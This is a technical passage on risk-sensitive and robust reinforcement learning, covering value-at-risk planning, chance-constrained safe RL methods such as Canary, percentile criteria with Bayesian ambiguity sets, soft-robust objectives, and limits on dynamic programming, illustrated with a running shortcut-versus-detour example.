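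The method's weakness is the number of possible totals. Ten legs with the same three rewards have only 66 different totals, but if each leg has its own three rewards, there can be 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Xia and Pan note that the number of targets can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

There is probably no efficient way to compute a quantile of the return exactly in general. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, prove that the problem is PP-hard, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP, even for a fixed policy in an MDP with two states and one action. It is hard because it can require counting subsets. If every step adds either a known amount or nothing, with equal probability, then the chance that the total stays below a threshold is the fraction of subsets of the amounts whose sum is below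 that threshold.

On the hardest instances, VaR under one known kernel is harder to compute than the worst-case expected return over a rectangular set of kernels. In practice, a planner can round each reward down to a multiple of a small unit to keep the number of possible total returns manageable. Rounding down can only lower the return, so the resulting floor is still valid.

### Adding the risk level to the state

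The controller can track the remaining budget instead of the remaining goal. Li, Zhong and Brandeau published such a method in 2022, called the "quantile Markov decision process", and Hau and colleagues later corrected its derivation. Earlier, in 1995, Filar, Krass and Ross had maximised a percentile of the long-run average reward but left discounted returns as an open problem.

The derivation begins with the next state s′, which has probability p(s′). The probability of missing a floor z is an average over next states:

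P(R < z) = Σ p(s′) · P(R < z | s′).

This average is at most α exactly when the planner can assign each next state a risk level β(s′), between 0 and 1, that satisfies two conditions. The probability of a miss after s′ must be at most β(s′), and the levels must average to at most α under p. For a given assignment, the largest z that meets the condition in every next state is the smallest of the conditional VaRs. The planner then looks for the best assignment:

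VaR_α(R) = max over β of min over s′ of VaR_β(s′)(R | s′), subject to Σ p(s′) β(s′) ≤ α.

A next state with a risk level of 1 drops out of the minimum, because missing the floor there is allowed with certainty. (Formally, VaR at level 1 is infinite.)

On the two-leg journey, the second leg is worth 60 at any risk level below 3%, and 100 at any level from 3% up to but not including 1. Suppose the planner takes the shortcut first, with α = 5%. A crash would cap the total at −900 unless its branch gets a risk level of 1, which uses 3 of the 5 percentage points. The branch without a crash has probability 97% and gets the remaining 2 points, so its risk level is 2/97, about 2.06%. This is too low for another shortcut, so the floor is 100 + 60 = 160. With α = 6%, the level would be 3/97, about 3.09%, which is enough for a second shortcut and a floor of 200.

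To choose a policy, the planner has to maximise this expression over actions as well:

max over policies of max over β of min over s′ of VaR_β(s′)(R | s′).

The maximisations over policies and over risk levels β can be done in either order, because together they find the best combination of the two. The planner can therefore fix β first. For a fixed β, the policy can act differently after each next state, so improving the outcome after one doesn't restrict what it does after another. The worst of these outcomes is highest when each is as high as possible, so the maximisation over policies can move inside the minimum. This gives a recursion in which the state includes the risk level. A similar decomposition of conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst α fraction of outcomes, has a minimisation in place of the maximisation over β, and swapping it with the maximisation over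 policies can change the result.

Hau and colleagues also show that randomising doesn't help. If choosing between two policies by coin toss misses z with probability at most α, then at least one of the two policies also misses z with probability at most α. A deterministic policy that tracks its risk level is therefore enough. This is a practical advantage over s-rectangular robust planning, where the best policy may have to be randomised.

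Li, Zhong and Brandeau stated their 2022 result for the lower quantile, but their recursion computes the upper one. To correct it for the lower quantile, the average of the risk levels must be strictly below α, rather than at most α. If a crash has a probability of exactly 5% and α = 5%, the weak inequality ignores the crash and gives a floor of 100, while the strict inequality gives the correct floor of −1000.

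The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the range of the remaining goal grows with the length of the run. But the risk level is continuous, so the planner usually has to restrict it to a grid. Once the risk level reaches 1, the definition of the optimal policy allows any action, which is another form of the indifference after a crash.

### Alternating between targets and policies

The two-level method of Xia and Pan avoids trying every possible target. It rests on an equivalence for the lower quantile: a policy's VaR exceeds λ exactly when its probability of returning λ or less is below α. The method goes through these steps:

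1. Start with any policy and compute its VaR, λ.
2. Find the policy with the lowest probability of returning λ or less, using the remaining goal as an extra state.
3. If that probability is below α, the new policy has a strictly higher VaR. Adopt it and return to step 1 with its VaR as the new λ.
4. Otherwise no policy can exceed λ, and the current policy is optimal.

At α = 5%, the search starts from two shortcuts, for which λ is −900. Two detours never return −900 or less, so the method adopts them, and λ rises to 120. A plan with one shortcut returns 120 or less only 3% of the time, so the method switches to it, and λ rises to 160. The lowest probability of returning 160 or less is 5.91%, which exceeds 5%, so the search stops. The search ends after finitely many rounds on any problem of this kind, because each round strictly improves the policy and there are finitely many deterministic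 policies.

The planner has to keep the policy from the second-to-last round. In the final round, the policy with two shortcuts minimises the probability of returning 160 or less, but its VaR is −900. Xia and Pan warn that targeting the optimal VaR usually gives the wrong policy in this way, and that the correct target is the next lower possible return. They report that the method is more efficient than the value iteration of Li, Zhong and Brandeau. The hardness result still applies to the method, because step 1 requires a quantile of the total.

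They also treat a different quantity, the quantile of the reward at a single step once the process has settled into its long-run behaviour. This is much easier to optimise, because the inner problem is an ordinary MDP with a penalty of 1 whenever the reward is λ or less, and a stationary policy is optimal. But the guarantee is weaker, because it limits the fraction of steps on which something goes wrong, not the total number of failures. A vehicle that takes the shortcut every day with a 3% crash risk has a long-run VaR of 100 at the 5% level, even though it will almost certainly crash within a year.

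### Learning a quantile policy

All these methods need the kernel. If a learner has to estimate it, a small estimation error can change VaR sharply. For example, if the estimated crash probability rises from 4.9% to 5.1%, the shortcut's VaR at the 5% level falls by 1100, while its expected return changes by about 2.

Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, measure a learner by its quantile regret. This is the gap between the best achievable quantile and the quantile of the policy in use, added up over T runs. Their algorithm keeps a set of kernels that fit the data and plans for the most favourable one, which is the opposite of robust planning and encourages exploration. With S states, A actions, H steps per run and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the regret is at most of order

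(2/κ)^(H+1) · H · √(SATH),

apart from logarithms. The constant κ is the size of the smallest jump in the distributions of future returns, so it can't exceed the probability of the rarest outcome. The square root means that the average regret per run eventually goes to zero. But with a crash probability of 3% and ten steps, the factor (2/κ)^H already exceeds 10¹⁸, so the bound says nothing about any realistic amount of data.

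The 2026 paper by Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues removes the exponential dependence on H by smoothing the objective. Its planner maximises the average of the quantiles in a short interval just below the target level τ, and shortens the interval as data accumulate. The regret is of order e^(τ/ρ) + H²√(SAT), again ignoring logarithmic factors, where ρ is the smallest gap, over all policies, between τ and the probability of falling below the quantile. On the one-leg journey with τ = 5% and a crash probability of 3%, ρ is 2 percentage points and e^(τ/ρ) is about 12. If the crash probability is 4.9%, ρ is 0.1 percentage points and e^(τ/ρ) exceeds 10²¹.

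They also prove that part of this sensitivity is unavoidable. On some problems, every learner has a regret of at least order (H/ρ)·√(AT) because it must determine whether a probability is above or below τ, a threshold that doesn't exist for expected returns.

The planner used in the experiment is simpler than the one in the proofs. It checks six candidate kernels, keeps one return distribution per state and step, and breaks ties by the mean return. The task is to sell an asset within ten periods, with 25 equally likely offers on a scale from 0 to 24. The learned policies were sensible. In the first period, the policy for the 10% quantile accepted any offer of 14 or more, while the policy for the 90% quantile accepted only 24.

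The algorithm had the lowest cumulative quantile gap of seven methods after 2000 runs. For the median, the gap was 1.15, against 9.13 for UCBVI, a standard method that maximises the expected return, and 114 for the third-best method. For the 90% quantile, it was 0.79 against 2.79. These are averages over three random seeds. For the 10% quantile, the only low quantile tested, the paper compares expected returns instead, and UCBVI's was much higher. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about the low quantiles that matter for safety.

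A planner can also learn without estimating a kernel. Hau and coauthors published a version of Q-learning for VaR in 2024. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues point out that it is guaranteed to converge but has no bound on regret during learning.

### Value-at-risk as a constraint

In robotics, designers more often maximise the expected reward and use VaR to limit a separate cost. They impose a chance constraint, P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε, where C is the total cost of a run and ℓ is its limit. Much of the older work on safe reinforcement learning limits the expected cost instead. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that a policy can keep the expected cost within the limit while individual runs often exceed it. If costs are symmetric around an average just below the limit, nearly half of all runs exceed it.

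Enforcing the chance constraint directly is difficult because a learner gets its information from violations, which are rare under a good policy. With ε = 2%, a batch of 100 runs contains about two. Gao and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the upper tail of the costs, which lets them estimate extreme quantiles from moderately bad runs. By a theorem of extreme value theory, the amounts by which a random quantity exceeds a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, under mild conditions on the original distribution. Gao and colleagues report fewer violations during training than their baselines. However, their implementation sets the threshold at the average cost, which isn't high, so the theorem gives only loose support for the fit.

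*Canary*, the method that Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, propose, uses only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability that any random variable exceeds its mean by a given amount. Applied to the chance constraint, it shows that P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε holds whenever μ is at most ℓ and

(1/ε − 1) · σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)².

For ε = 2%, the factor on the left is 49, so the limit must lie at least seven standard deviations above the mean. For a normal distribution, about two would be enough. This wider margin rules out some policies that satisfy the chance constraint, but its validity does not depend on the shape of the distribution. To estimate σ step by step, Canary adds the accumulated cost to the state, much as the exact methods add the remaining goal.

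Tangri and Calliess compared it with four other learning methods on three simulated tasks. In EcoAnt, a legged robot runs forward on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot drives to a target past hazards. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid and incurs a cost for each icy tile it enters. PPO is a standard method with no constraint. CPO used the chance constraint directly, while CPPO and CVaR-CPO constrained the CVaR of the cost, which is stricter than constraining its VaR. Each method trained 30 controllers per task with ε = 2%. Each table cell gives the average violation rate in the second half of training, the share of controllers that stayed within the 2% limit, and the average reward.

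| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%; 100%; 81 | 1.1%; 87%; 4.0 | 1.6%; 87%; 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%; 0%; 123 | 1.5%; 87%; 6.4 | 2.0%; 53%; 0.93 |
| CPO | 3.0%; 0%; 203 | 6.0%; 0%; 12.1 | 4.1%; 7%; 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8%; 3%; 48 | 4.5%; 47%; 7.3 | 35.4%; 0%; 1.0 |
| PPO | 69.4%; 0%; 1321 | 51.2%; 0%; 69.0 | 30.8%; 0%; 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, but on PointGoal and IcyLake, 13% of its controllers still broke the constraint. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO produced just as many safe controllers and earned a higher reward. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every Canary controller settled at a point that violated Cantelli's condition, so the low violation rates there came from the slack in the inequality. Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how far one update can break their condition, but the bound grows without limit as the discount factor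 for costs approaches 1, and the experiments used undiscounted costs.

Canary's main advantage, stable estimates for small ε, requires most runs to have some cost, like the battery use in EcoAnt. In the case that matters most in this comparison, the only cost is a rare crash. Most runs then have zero cost, and the mean and standard deviation are as hard to estimate as the crash probability.

Methods that use the common shortcut of assuming a normally distributed total cost can greatly underestimate violation rates. Given the means and standard deviations that Canary reached, a normal distribution would predict violation rates of around one in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal. The actual rates were about two million times higher on EcoAnt and thirty thousand times higher on PointGoal.

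### The case for quantiles

Despite these difficulties, a VaR floor is easier to understand than a robust floor because it describes individual journeys rather than an average. A passenger or regulator who is told that at most one journey in twenty returns less than 160 can decide whether one in twenty is acceptable.

An operator can also check the promise by counting failures. If at most 5% of journeys fall below the floor, the probability of 11 or more failures in 100 independent journeys is at most about 1%, so a count that high is good evidence that the model is wrong. Stricter promises take longer to check. At a level of 0.1%, an operator would need thousands of journeys to see even a few failures.

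A VaR planner also doesn't have to choose an ambiguity set. The level α is easy to interpret, whereas few people could say whether a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.02 is too large for a particular road. But the planner avoids that choice only by treating the kernel as known. If the kernel is estimated from a hundred test trips with three crashes, the sample is too small to guarantee that at most one journey in twenty will end in a crash.

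## The percentile criterion as a quantile over possible models

Unlike VaR of return, the percentile criterion of Delage and Mannor doesn't require a known kernel. If P̃ is a kernel drawn from the planner's beliefs, the two criteria are

- **Percentile criterion:** VaR_δ[ E(R | π, P̃) ], a quantile over kernels.
- **VaR of return:** VaR_α[ R | π, P ], a quantile over runs under one kernel P.

With a δ of 5%, the planner accepts a 5% chance that the true kernel gives an average return below the floor. If it does, the average stays below the floor however many trips the vehicle makes.

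### Three crashes in a hundred trips

Suppose that, before any testing, the planner considers every crash probability p between 0 and 1 equally likely. Bayes' rule turns 3 crashes and 97 safe trips into a Beta(4, 98) distribution, whose two parameters are the counts plus one. Its mean is 4/102, about 3.9%, and 5% of its probability lies above about 7.5%. The shortcut's expected return, 100 − 1100p, falls as p rises, so with 95% confidence it is at least 100 − 1100 × 0.075 = 17.5.

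The detour guarantees 60, so the percentile planner takes it. Under the posterior, the shortcut has an almost exactly even chance of being the better route, so the planner would choose it only with a δ of about 50%. If testing continued to produce three crashes per hundred trips, the shortcut's floor would reach 60 after about 2,400 trips and 72 crashes.

The floor also depends on the prior. A uniform prior gives even odds that more than half of all trips on the shortcut end in a crash, which is implausible for a road. A planner with records from similar roads could start from a more realistic prior and would usually get a tighter floor.

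### Why planners settle for approximations

The one-leg floor requires only a quantile of one unknown probability. With many states, the planner has to find the policy with the highest quantile, which is NP-hard in general. Mannor (2007) notes in *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty* that the problem is NP-hard even when the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain.

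The problem becomes easy if the uncertain rewards follow a normal distribution. Let x list a policy's expected discounted visits to each state and action. With known transitions, the expected return is the sum of visits times rewards, so it is also normally distributed, with mean μᵀx and variance xᵀΘx, where μ and Θ are the mean and covariance of the rewards. At 95% confidence, the planner maximises

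μᵀx − 1.645 · √(xᵀΘx),

which is the ordinary objective minus a penalty for uncertainty. Standard solvers for convex problems can handle it. For uncertain transitions, Delage and Mannor used a second-order approximation, which Mannor described as tractable for about 1,000 states.

Exact methods for uncertain transitions work only on small problems. According to *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle, 2021), these methods relied on mixed-integer programs, in which binary variables encode the policy and other variables hold its values under each possible kernel. Most later work therefore looks for a good lower bound on the percentile criterion, usually by solving a robust MDP.

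### From a confidence region to a floor

To get a percentile floor from a robust MDP, the planner has to build an ambiguity set, ideally a rectangular one, that contains the true kernel with probability 1 − δ.

The standard construction puts an L1 ball around the observed frequencies for each state and action. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give its radius, which one can derive as follows:

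1. The L1 distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities is twice the largest amount by which any group of next states is over-represented in the data.
2. For one group and n observations, Hoeffding's inequality says that this excess is more than ψ/2 with probability at most e^(−nψ²/2).
3. There are 2^S groups of next states, and SA pairs of state and action. By the union bound, the probability that at least one event happens is at most the sum of the events' probabilities. The chance that any ball misses its target is therefore at most SA · 2^S · e^(−nψ²/2).
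4. Setting this equal to δ gives the radius:

ψ = √( (2/n) · log( SA · 2^S / δ ) ).

For an MDP with 50 states, 5 actions and δ = 5%, the logarithm is about 43. Shrinking the radius to 0.2 takes about 2,160 observations of each state-action pair, or 540,000 in total. With 21 or fewer observations of a pair, the radius exceeds 2, the largest possible L1 distance, so the set contains every possible transition distribution.

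Most of that data requirement comes from the 2^S groups of next states. The union over states and actions contributes only log 250, about 5.5. If the planner knew how the next states rank by value, only groups of the form "the k best states" would matter, and there are S of them. The radius would then contain log(S²A/δ), and 620 observations per pair would be enough. Petrik and Russell use this smaller set as a benchmark, since a planner rarely knows the ranking in advance.

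A Bayesian planner can replace the inequality with samples. The planner draws many kernels from the posterior, measures how far each sampled row lies from the mean row, and picks the radius that leaves out a fraction δ/(SA) of the samples. The 95% for the resulting credible region describes the planner's beliefs about the kernel given a fixed dataset, whereas the Hoeffding region gives a valid floor for at least 95% of the datasets that the true kernel could produce, whatever that kernel is.

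The table compares the resulting floors for the one-leg shortcut, where only one row is uncertain.

| Method, 95% confidence | Highest crash probability considered | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior quantile | 7.5% | 17.5 |
| Credible interval with 2.5% in each tail | 8.4% | about 7 |
| Hoeffding region around 3% | 17.8% | about −96 |

### Why covering the true kernel is wasteful

The credible interval in the table runs from 1.1% to 8.4%. It uses half of the allowed error to exclude crash probabilities below 1.1%, even though a safer road can't make the floor invalid. For this one policy, an ambiguity set containing only 7.5% would be enough. The planner is certain that the true crash probability isn't exactly 7.5%, yet the resulting floor of 17.5 is valid with 95% confidence.

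If the uncertainty set contains the true kernel, the lower bound is valid for every policy and every table of state values at once. Petrik and Russell point out that the planner needs the bound to hold only for the policy and table it computes.

With three or more next states, the waste can be larger. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) uses an action with three outcomes, as do Behzadian and colleagues. Two of the outcomes pay 0.25 and the third pays −1. The posterior is roughly what a planner would believe after seeing each good outcome ten times and the bad one once. Much of the uncertainty is about how the probability divides between the two good outcomes, which doesn't affect the return. An L1 ball must be large enough to cover this harmless uncertainty too, and nature can then use the whole radius to make the bad outcome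 more likely.

At 80% confidence, the bad outcome's probability is at most about 7.7%, so the exact floor is 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.077, about 0.153. The credible region of Lobo and colleagues guaranteed only 0.025, and the unweighted set of Behzadian and colleagues only −0.06. (Their better methods gave 0.17 and 0.16. These slightly exceed the exact floor, probably because both groups worked from samples.)

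Requiring every row to be covered at once is a second source of excess conservatism. Suppose a journey has two shortcuts, each with its own record of three crashes in a hundred trips, and the planner's beliefs about them are independent. The union bound allows each shortcut an error probability of 2.5%, which gives a floor of about 7 per shortcut and 14 for the journey. But the 5% quantile of the journey's expected return is about 60, because it is unlikely that both shortcuts are much worse than their records suggest. Replacing the union bound with an exact calculation hardly helps, since it raises the allowed error per shortcut only from 2.5% to 2.53%. The floor of 14 is so low because the method requires a valid floor for each shortcut, while the planner needs only one for the total.

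### Sets shaped by the value function

Petrik and Russell's method, RSVF, drops the requirement that the ambiguity set cover the kernel. Given a table of values v, it computes for each row of the kernel the number g that the expected next value exceeds with confidence 1 − δ/(SA). An ambiguity set then gives a valid bound for that row exactly when it contains at least one distribution whose expected next value is g or less. These distributions lie on one side of a hyperplane through the probability simplex.

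This is circular, because the right set depends on v, and v depends on the set. RSVF builds up a list of candidate tables:

1. Start with one table of values.
2. For each state and action, find the smallest L1 ball that touches the required side for every table on the list. The centre of the ball may move.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls.
4. If the balls also touch the required side for the new table, stop. Otherwise add the table to the list and go back to step 2.

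The final floor is valid with confidence 1 − δ. The loop may never stop by itself, but after a fixed number of rounds the planner can fall back on credible regions for the rows that still fail. The argument depends on the Bayesian meaning of confidence, since once the data are fixed, the computed table is too, and only the kernel is random.

In 2019, Petrik and Russell tested RSVF on simulated data. In the simplest test, one action could lead to any of five states, worth 1 to 5, with a uniform prior and 200 datasets. A floor with 95% confidence should fail about 5% of the time. RSVF's floors failed at that rate, while floors based on Hoeffding's inequality and on credible regions never failed, so they were lower than necessary.

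RSVF was still too cautious on complete MDPs. The tests were RiverSwim, a standard benchmark in which an agent tries to swim up a river, and a model of a growing pest population with 20 population levels. RSVF gave tighter floors than credible regions on both, but no floor from any robust method failed. This caution is expected, because RSVF still applies the union bound to every state and action.

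### Weighted distances

Behzadian and colleagues keep the requirement to cover the kernel, but change the shape of the set. They prove that the gap between the best percentile floor and the robust floor is at most

(1/(1 − γ)) · the largest span of any row's set,

where the span is the largest difference in expected value between two distributions in the set. A set can have a large volume and a small span if it is wide only in directions that hardly affect the value.

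Their algorithm first solves the ordinary MDP for the mean kernel to get approximate values. It then gives each next state a weight that grows with its value's distance from the middle of the range. Shifting probability to or from heavily weighted states uses up more of the radius, which limits the most damaging shifts nature can make. Changing the weights changes how often the set contains the true kernel, so the algorithm then recomputes the radius. Choosing the weights takes time proportional to the number of next states. The planner can also give physically impossible transitions an infinite weight, which removes one drawback of L1 balls.

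A 2021 study compared floors at 95% confidence on five benchmarks. The table gives each floor's loss, which is how far it lies below the best expected return under the mean kernel, divided by the absolute value of that return. A loss of zero is probably unattainable, because even the best percentile floor is usually below that return.

| Domain | Bayesian, equal weights | Bayesian, optimised | Frequentist, equal weights | Frequentist, optimised |
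|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

All these sets are L1 balls. In the Bayesian case, optimising the weights reduced the loss by a factor of 2.8 on average and made a large difference on every domain except inventory. In the frequentist case, the weights barely helped on population growth and cart-pole, and most of the floors were too low to be of much use. Strictly speaking, the frequentist bounds also require the planner to choose the weights from different data than those used to set the radius.

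### Quantiles inside the Bellman equation

Lobo and colleagues do without an explicit ambiguity set. Their operator replaces the minimum over a set with a quantile over the posterior:

(Tv)(s) = max over a of VaR_β[ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ) ].

The level β can't simply equal δ, because small chances of error in separate states add up, as the crash risks on two shortcuts did for VaR of return.

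Lobo and colleagues therefore set β = δ/S. For the final policy and its table, the true one-step value in any given state falls below the computed one with probability at most δ/S. A union bound over the S states, rather than the 2^S groups, then shows that with probability at least 1 − δ this happens in no state. In that case, applying the true Bellman operator to the table never lowers any entry, and repeated application converges to the policy's true value, so the table is a lower bound on that value.

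In practice, the algorithm draws M kernels from the posterior. For each state and action, it computes one value per kernel and takes the quantile of those values. Doing this for all states and actions takes time of order S²AM per round. M has to be large because, with 50 states and δ = 5%, the algorithm needs the 0.1% quantile. With 1,000 sampled kernels, that quantile depends on only the one or two lowest values.

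The operator is equivalent to a robust MDP whose ambiguity set changes with the values. Lobo and colleagues compare the size of this set with that of a credible region, assuming enough data that the posterior is nearly normal. At 95% confidence per row, the credible region extends about 1.5 times as far as the ambiguity set in some direction with 3 next states, and about 5 times as far with 50. The ratio grows roughly with the square root of the number of next states.

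Rare crashes are far from this limit. A normal approximation to the Beta(4, 98) posterior puts the 95% bound on the crash probability at 7.1%, which gives a floor of 22 instead of the true 17.5. At the 0.1% level, the approximate bound is 9.8% and the true one is 12.3%, so the approximation gives a floor of −8 when the true floor is −35. A planner worried about rare events should therefore use the sampled version of the algorithm rather than the faster version that assumes normality.

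The 2023 experiments covered RiverSwim, inventory management and two versions of the pest model. The table gives the 5% quantile of each policy's expected return over a separate set of test kernels.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population (small) | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile operator, sampled | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Quantile operator, normal | 67.3 | 453 | −4,006 | −4,570 |
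| Credible region, optimised weights | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Credible region, equal weights | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 461 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Hoeffding region | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

The credible regions here are L1 balls. The quantile operator was clearly better than all of them on the pest models. On RiverSwim its lead was well within the margin of error, and on inventory it only narrowly beat the optimised weights. With δ = 30%, the soft-robust method did better on RiverSwim and the larger pest model. The test kernels came from the same posterior as the training kernels, so the experiments don't show what happens when the prior is wrong. Like rectangular sets, the operator doesn't account for any link between the errors in different states.

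### Soft-robust criteria

The percentile criterion ignores how bad returns are under the worst fraction δ of kernels. If the planner gives 4% credence to a crash probability of 50%, a floor that holds with 95% credence doesn't reflect that risk. The criterion also ignores the average return over kernels, so it can't distinguish between two policies with the same quantile but very different means.

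Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, respond to both problems with a weighted average:

(1 − λ) · [ mean of E(R | π, P̃) ] + λ · [ CVaR of E(R | π, P̃) ].

Both terms summarise the expected return over kernels. On the one-leg journey, the shortcut's expected return averages about 57 over the Beta(4, 98) posterior and about 3 over the worst 5% of kernels, compared with a percentile floor of 17.5. With λ = ½, the soft-robust value is about 30, and the planner takes the detour.

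An equivalent formulation lets nature reweight the planner's beliefs within limits. With λ = ½ and a 5% tail, nature can multiply the probability of any kernel by a factor between 0.5 and 10.5, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. The soft-robust value is the lowest mean return that nature can produce this way. It is a 95% floor only if λ is 1, because otherwise the mean can raise it above the quantile.

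They also show that treating the kernel as static avoids the optimiser's curse, in which a planner who picks the policy with the highest estimated return tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. With λ = 0, the static criterion chooses the policy with the highest mean return over the posterior, and its estimate is right on average. With a positive λ, the true return is on average at least as high as the estimate. In a test with 5 states, 3 actions and 100 observations, planning with the observed frequencies clearly overestimated the return, and planning with the mean kernel reduced the error only slightly. These results assume that the planner's prior matches the process that generates the true kernels.

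Finding the best soft-robust policy is NP-hard, and the best policy may have to be randomised or depend on the past. Their exact method, a mixed-integer program, is therefore limited to deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. They argue that deterministic policies can be an advantage in medicine, where randomising treatment outside a trial may be unethical. Such a policy can still benefit from a static kernel, because a cancer patient's current state may show how the patient responds to chemotherapy.

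### The limits of dynamic programming

All these methods approximate a quantile, or another summary of the posterior, because no exact Bellman equation for it is available. Benyamine and colleagues prove in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* that, under certain assumptions, such an equation can't exist. Their theorem has five premises:

1. The kernel is random with a known distribution, and the objective applies a risk measure ρ to the policy's expected return under that kernel.
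2. The risk measure is law-invariant. If two policies have the same distribution of expected returns over kernels, they get the same score.
3. It is monotone, so a policy that does at least as well under every kernel never gets a lower score. It also isn't constant.
4. The kernel's rows for different states are independent, and the possible kernels form a convex set.
5. Dynamic programming gives exact answers. A Bellman equation with one value per original state, and with ρ applied at each step, has to hold for every finite MDP that satisfies premise 4.

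For static kernels, the only risk measures that satisfy all five premises are the worst case and the best case. For resampled kernels, the expectation also qualifies. The result is the same whether premise 5 concerns evaluating a fixed policy or searching for the best one. Premise 4 makes the theorem stronger because it requires the Bellman equation to hold only on the problems where it holds most easily, and without that restriction even the worst case would not satisfy the premises.

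The two shortcuts with separate test records show why the percentile criterion has no exact Bellman equation. In a Bellman equation that uses the 5% quantile, the second leg has a value of 17.5, and adding the first leg gives a total of 35. The true 5% quantile for the journey is about 60. An exact equation would require the score of a sum of independent quantities to equal the sum of their scores, and neither quantiles nor CVaR have this property.

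The proof uses a small MDP to derive this additivity, along with the requirement that doubling all returns doubles the score. Mu and colleagues showed in 2024 that any monotone, law-invariant and additive measure is a mixture of entropic risk measures, averages that weight outcomes exponentially. Most of these mixtures violate the doubling rule, so only blends of the worst case, the mean and the best case remain.

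The measure must also score a product of independent non-negative quantities as the product of their scores, because a Bellman equation multiplies an uncertain transition probability by an uncertain future value. This rules out blends of the worst and best cases. For example, a measure that averages the two cases gives ½ to each of two independent quantities that range from 0 to 1. Their product also ranges from 0 to 1, so it scores ½ instead of the required ¼.

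The mean passes these tests but fails when the kernel is static. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, a process earns 1 at each step until it ends, and it continues after each step with an unknown probability, uniform between 0 and 1. With γ = ½, its mean value is 2 log 2, about 1.386. Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives about 1.347. The result is too low because a process that survives one step is more likely to have a high survival probability, but the calculation uses a fresh draw at each step.

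Requiring continuity instead of monotonicity, so that small changes in the distribution can't cause large changes in the score, also rules out the worst-case and best-case measures. Then no measure works for static kernels, and only the expectation works for resampled ones.

The Bellman operators that the theorem excludes can still converge. If a risk measure is monotone, and adding a known constant to the return adds the same constant to the risk measure, then the operator is a contraction with a unique fixed point. But that fixed point is generally not the policy's score, as with the value of 35 for the two shortcuts.

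The worst case is the only exact option left for a cautious planner with a static kernel, but it is useless when taken over the whole posterior. The Beta(4, 98) distribution has positive density at every crash probability between 0 and 100%, so the shortcut's worst-case return is −1000 however many safe trips the planner observes. To get a useful lower bound on the return, the planner must first exclude unlikely kernels, which is the purpose of confidence and credible regions.

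### Ways around the theorem

Benyamine and colleagues leave several routes open, each of which drops one of the premises or gives up dynamic programming.

Premise 5 allows only one value per original state, so the planner can add information to the state. Exact methods for VaR of return do this by tracking the remaining goal or risk. This makes the problem larger, and it may still be too hard to solve. Benyamine and colleagues list percentile optimisation as NP-hard for both static and resampled kernels.

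Another option is to give up law-invariance and apply a risk measure at every step. Such nested measures satisfy a Bellman equation by construction, but the resulting number is hard to interpret. The 35 for two shortcuts is a 5% quantile of a sum that already contains a 5% quantile, and few passengers or regulators could explain what that guarantees. The operator of Lobo and colleagues has the same nested form, but it uses stricter levels, so the nested number is a valid bound on the percentile, though a loose one when there are many states.

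A planner might also track several risk measures together, even though none of them satisfies a Bellman equation alone. Some methods in distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole distribution of returns, do this. Benyamine and colleagues leave the extension to uncertain kernels for future work.

Finally, the planner can improve a policy by taking gradient steps on the objective, which requires only an estimate of the gradient and no Bellman equation for the risk measure. However, the best policy may depend on the whole history, so a search among policies that use only the current state can miss it.

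## When risk aversion and robustness are the same problem

A soft-robust planner lets an adversary reweight the planner's beliefs about the kernel. Similarly, when the kernel is known and outcomes vary only by chance, a risk-averse planner using any of a large class of risk measures makes the same choices as one who lets an adversary shift probability towards bad outcomes. A risk-averse policy therefore gives some protection when the model is wrong, but how much depends on whether the risk measure applies once to the whole return or again at every step.

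### The duality theorem

A risk measure ρ summarises a random return by a single number, with higher numbers better here. It is coherent if it obeys four axioms for all returns X and Y:

1. If X is at least as high as Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
2. Adding a known constant to X adds the same constant to ρ(X).
3. Multiplying X by a positive factor multiplies ρ(X) by that factor.
4. ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so combining two risks never makes them worse than they are separately.

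Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, give the duality theorem in terms of costs. For returns, it says that a risk measure with a mild continuity property is coherent exactly when there is a set 𝒬 of probability distributions with

ρ(X) = min over q in 𝒬 of E_q(X).

The distributions in 𝒬 must give probability zero to every outcome that the nominal distribution rules out.

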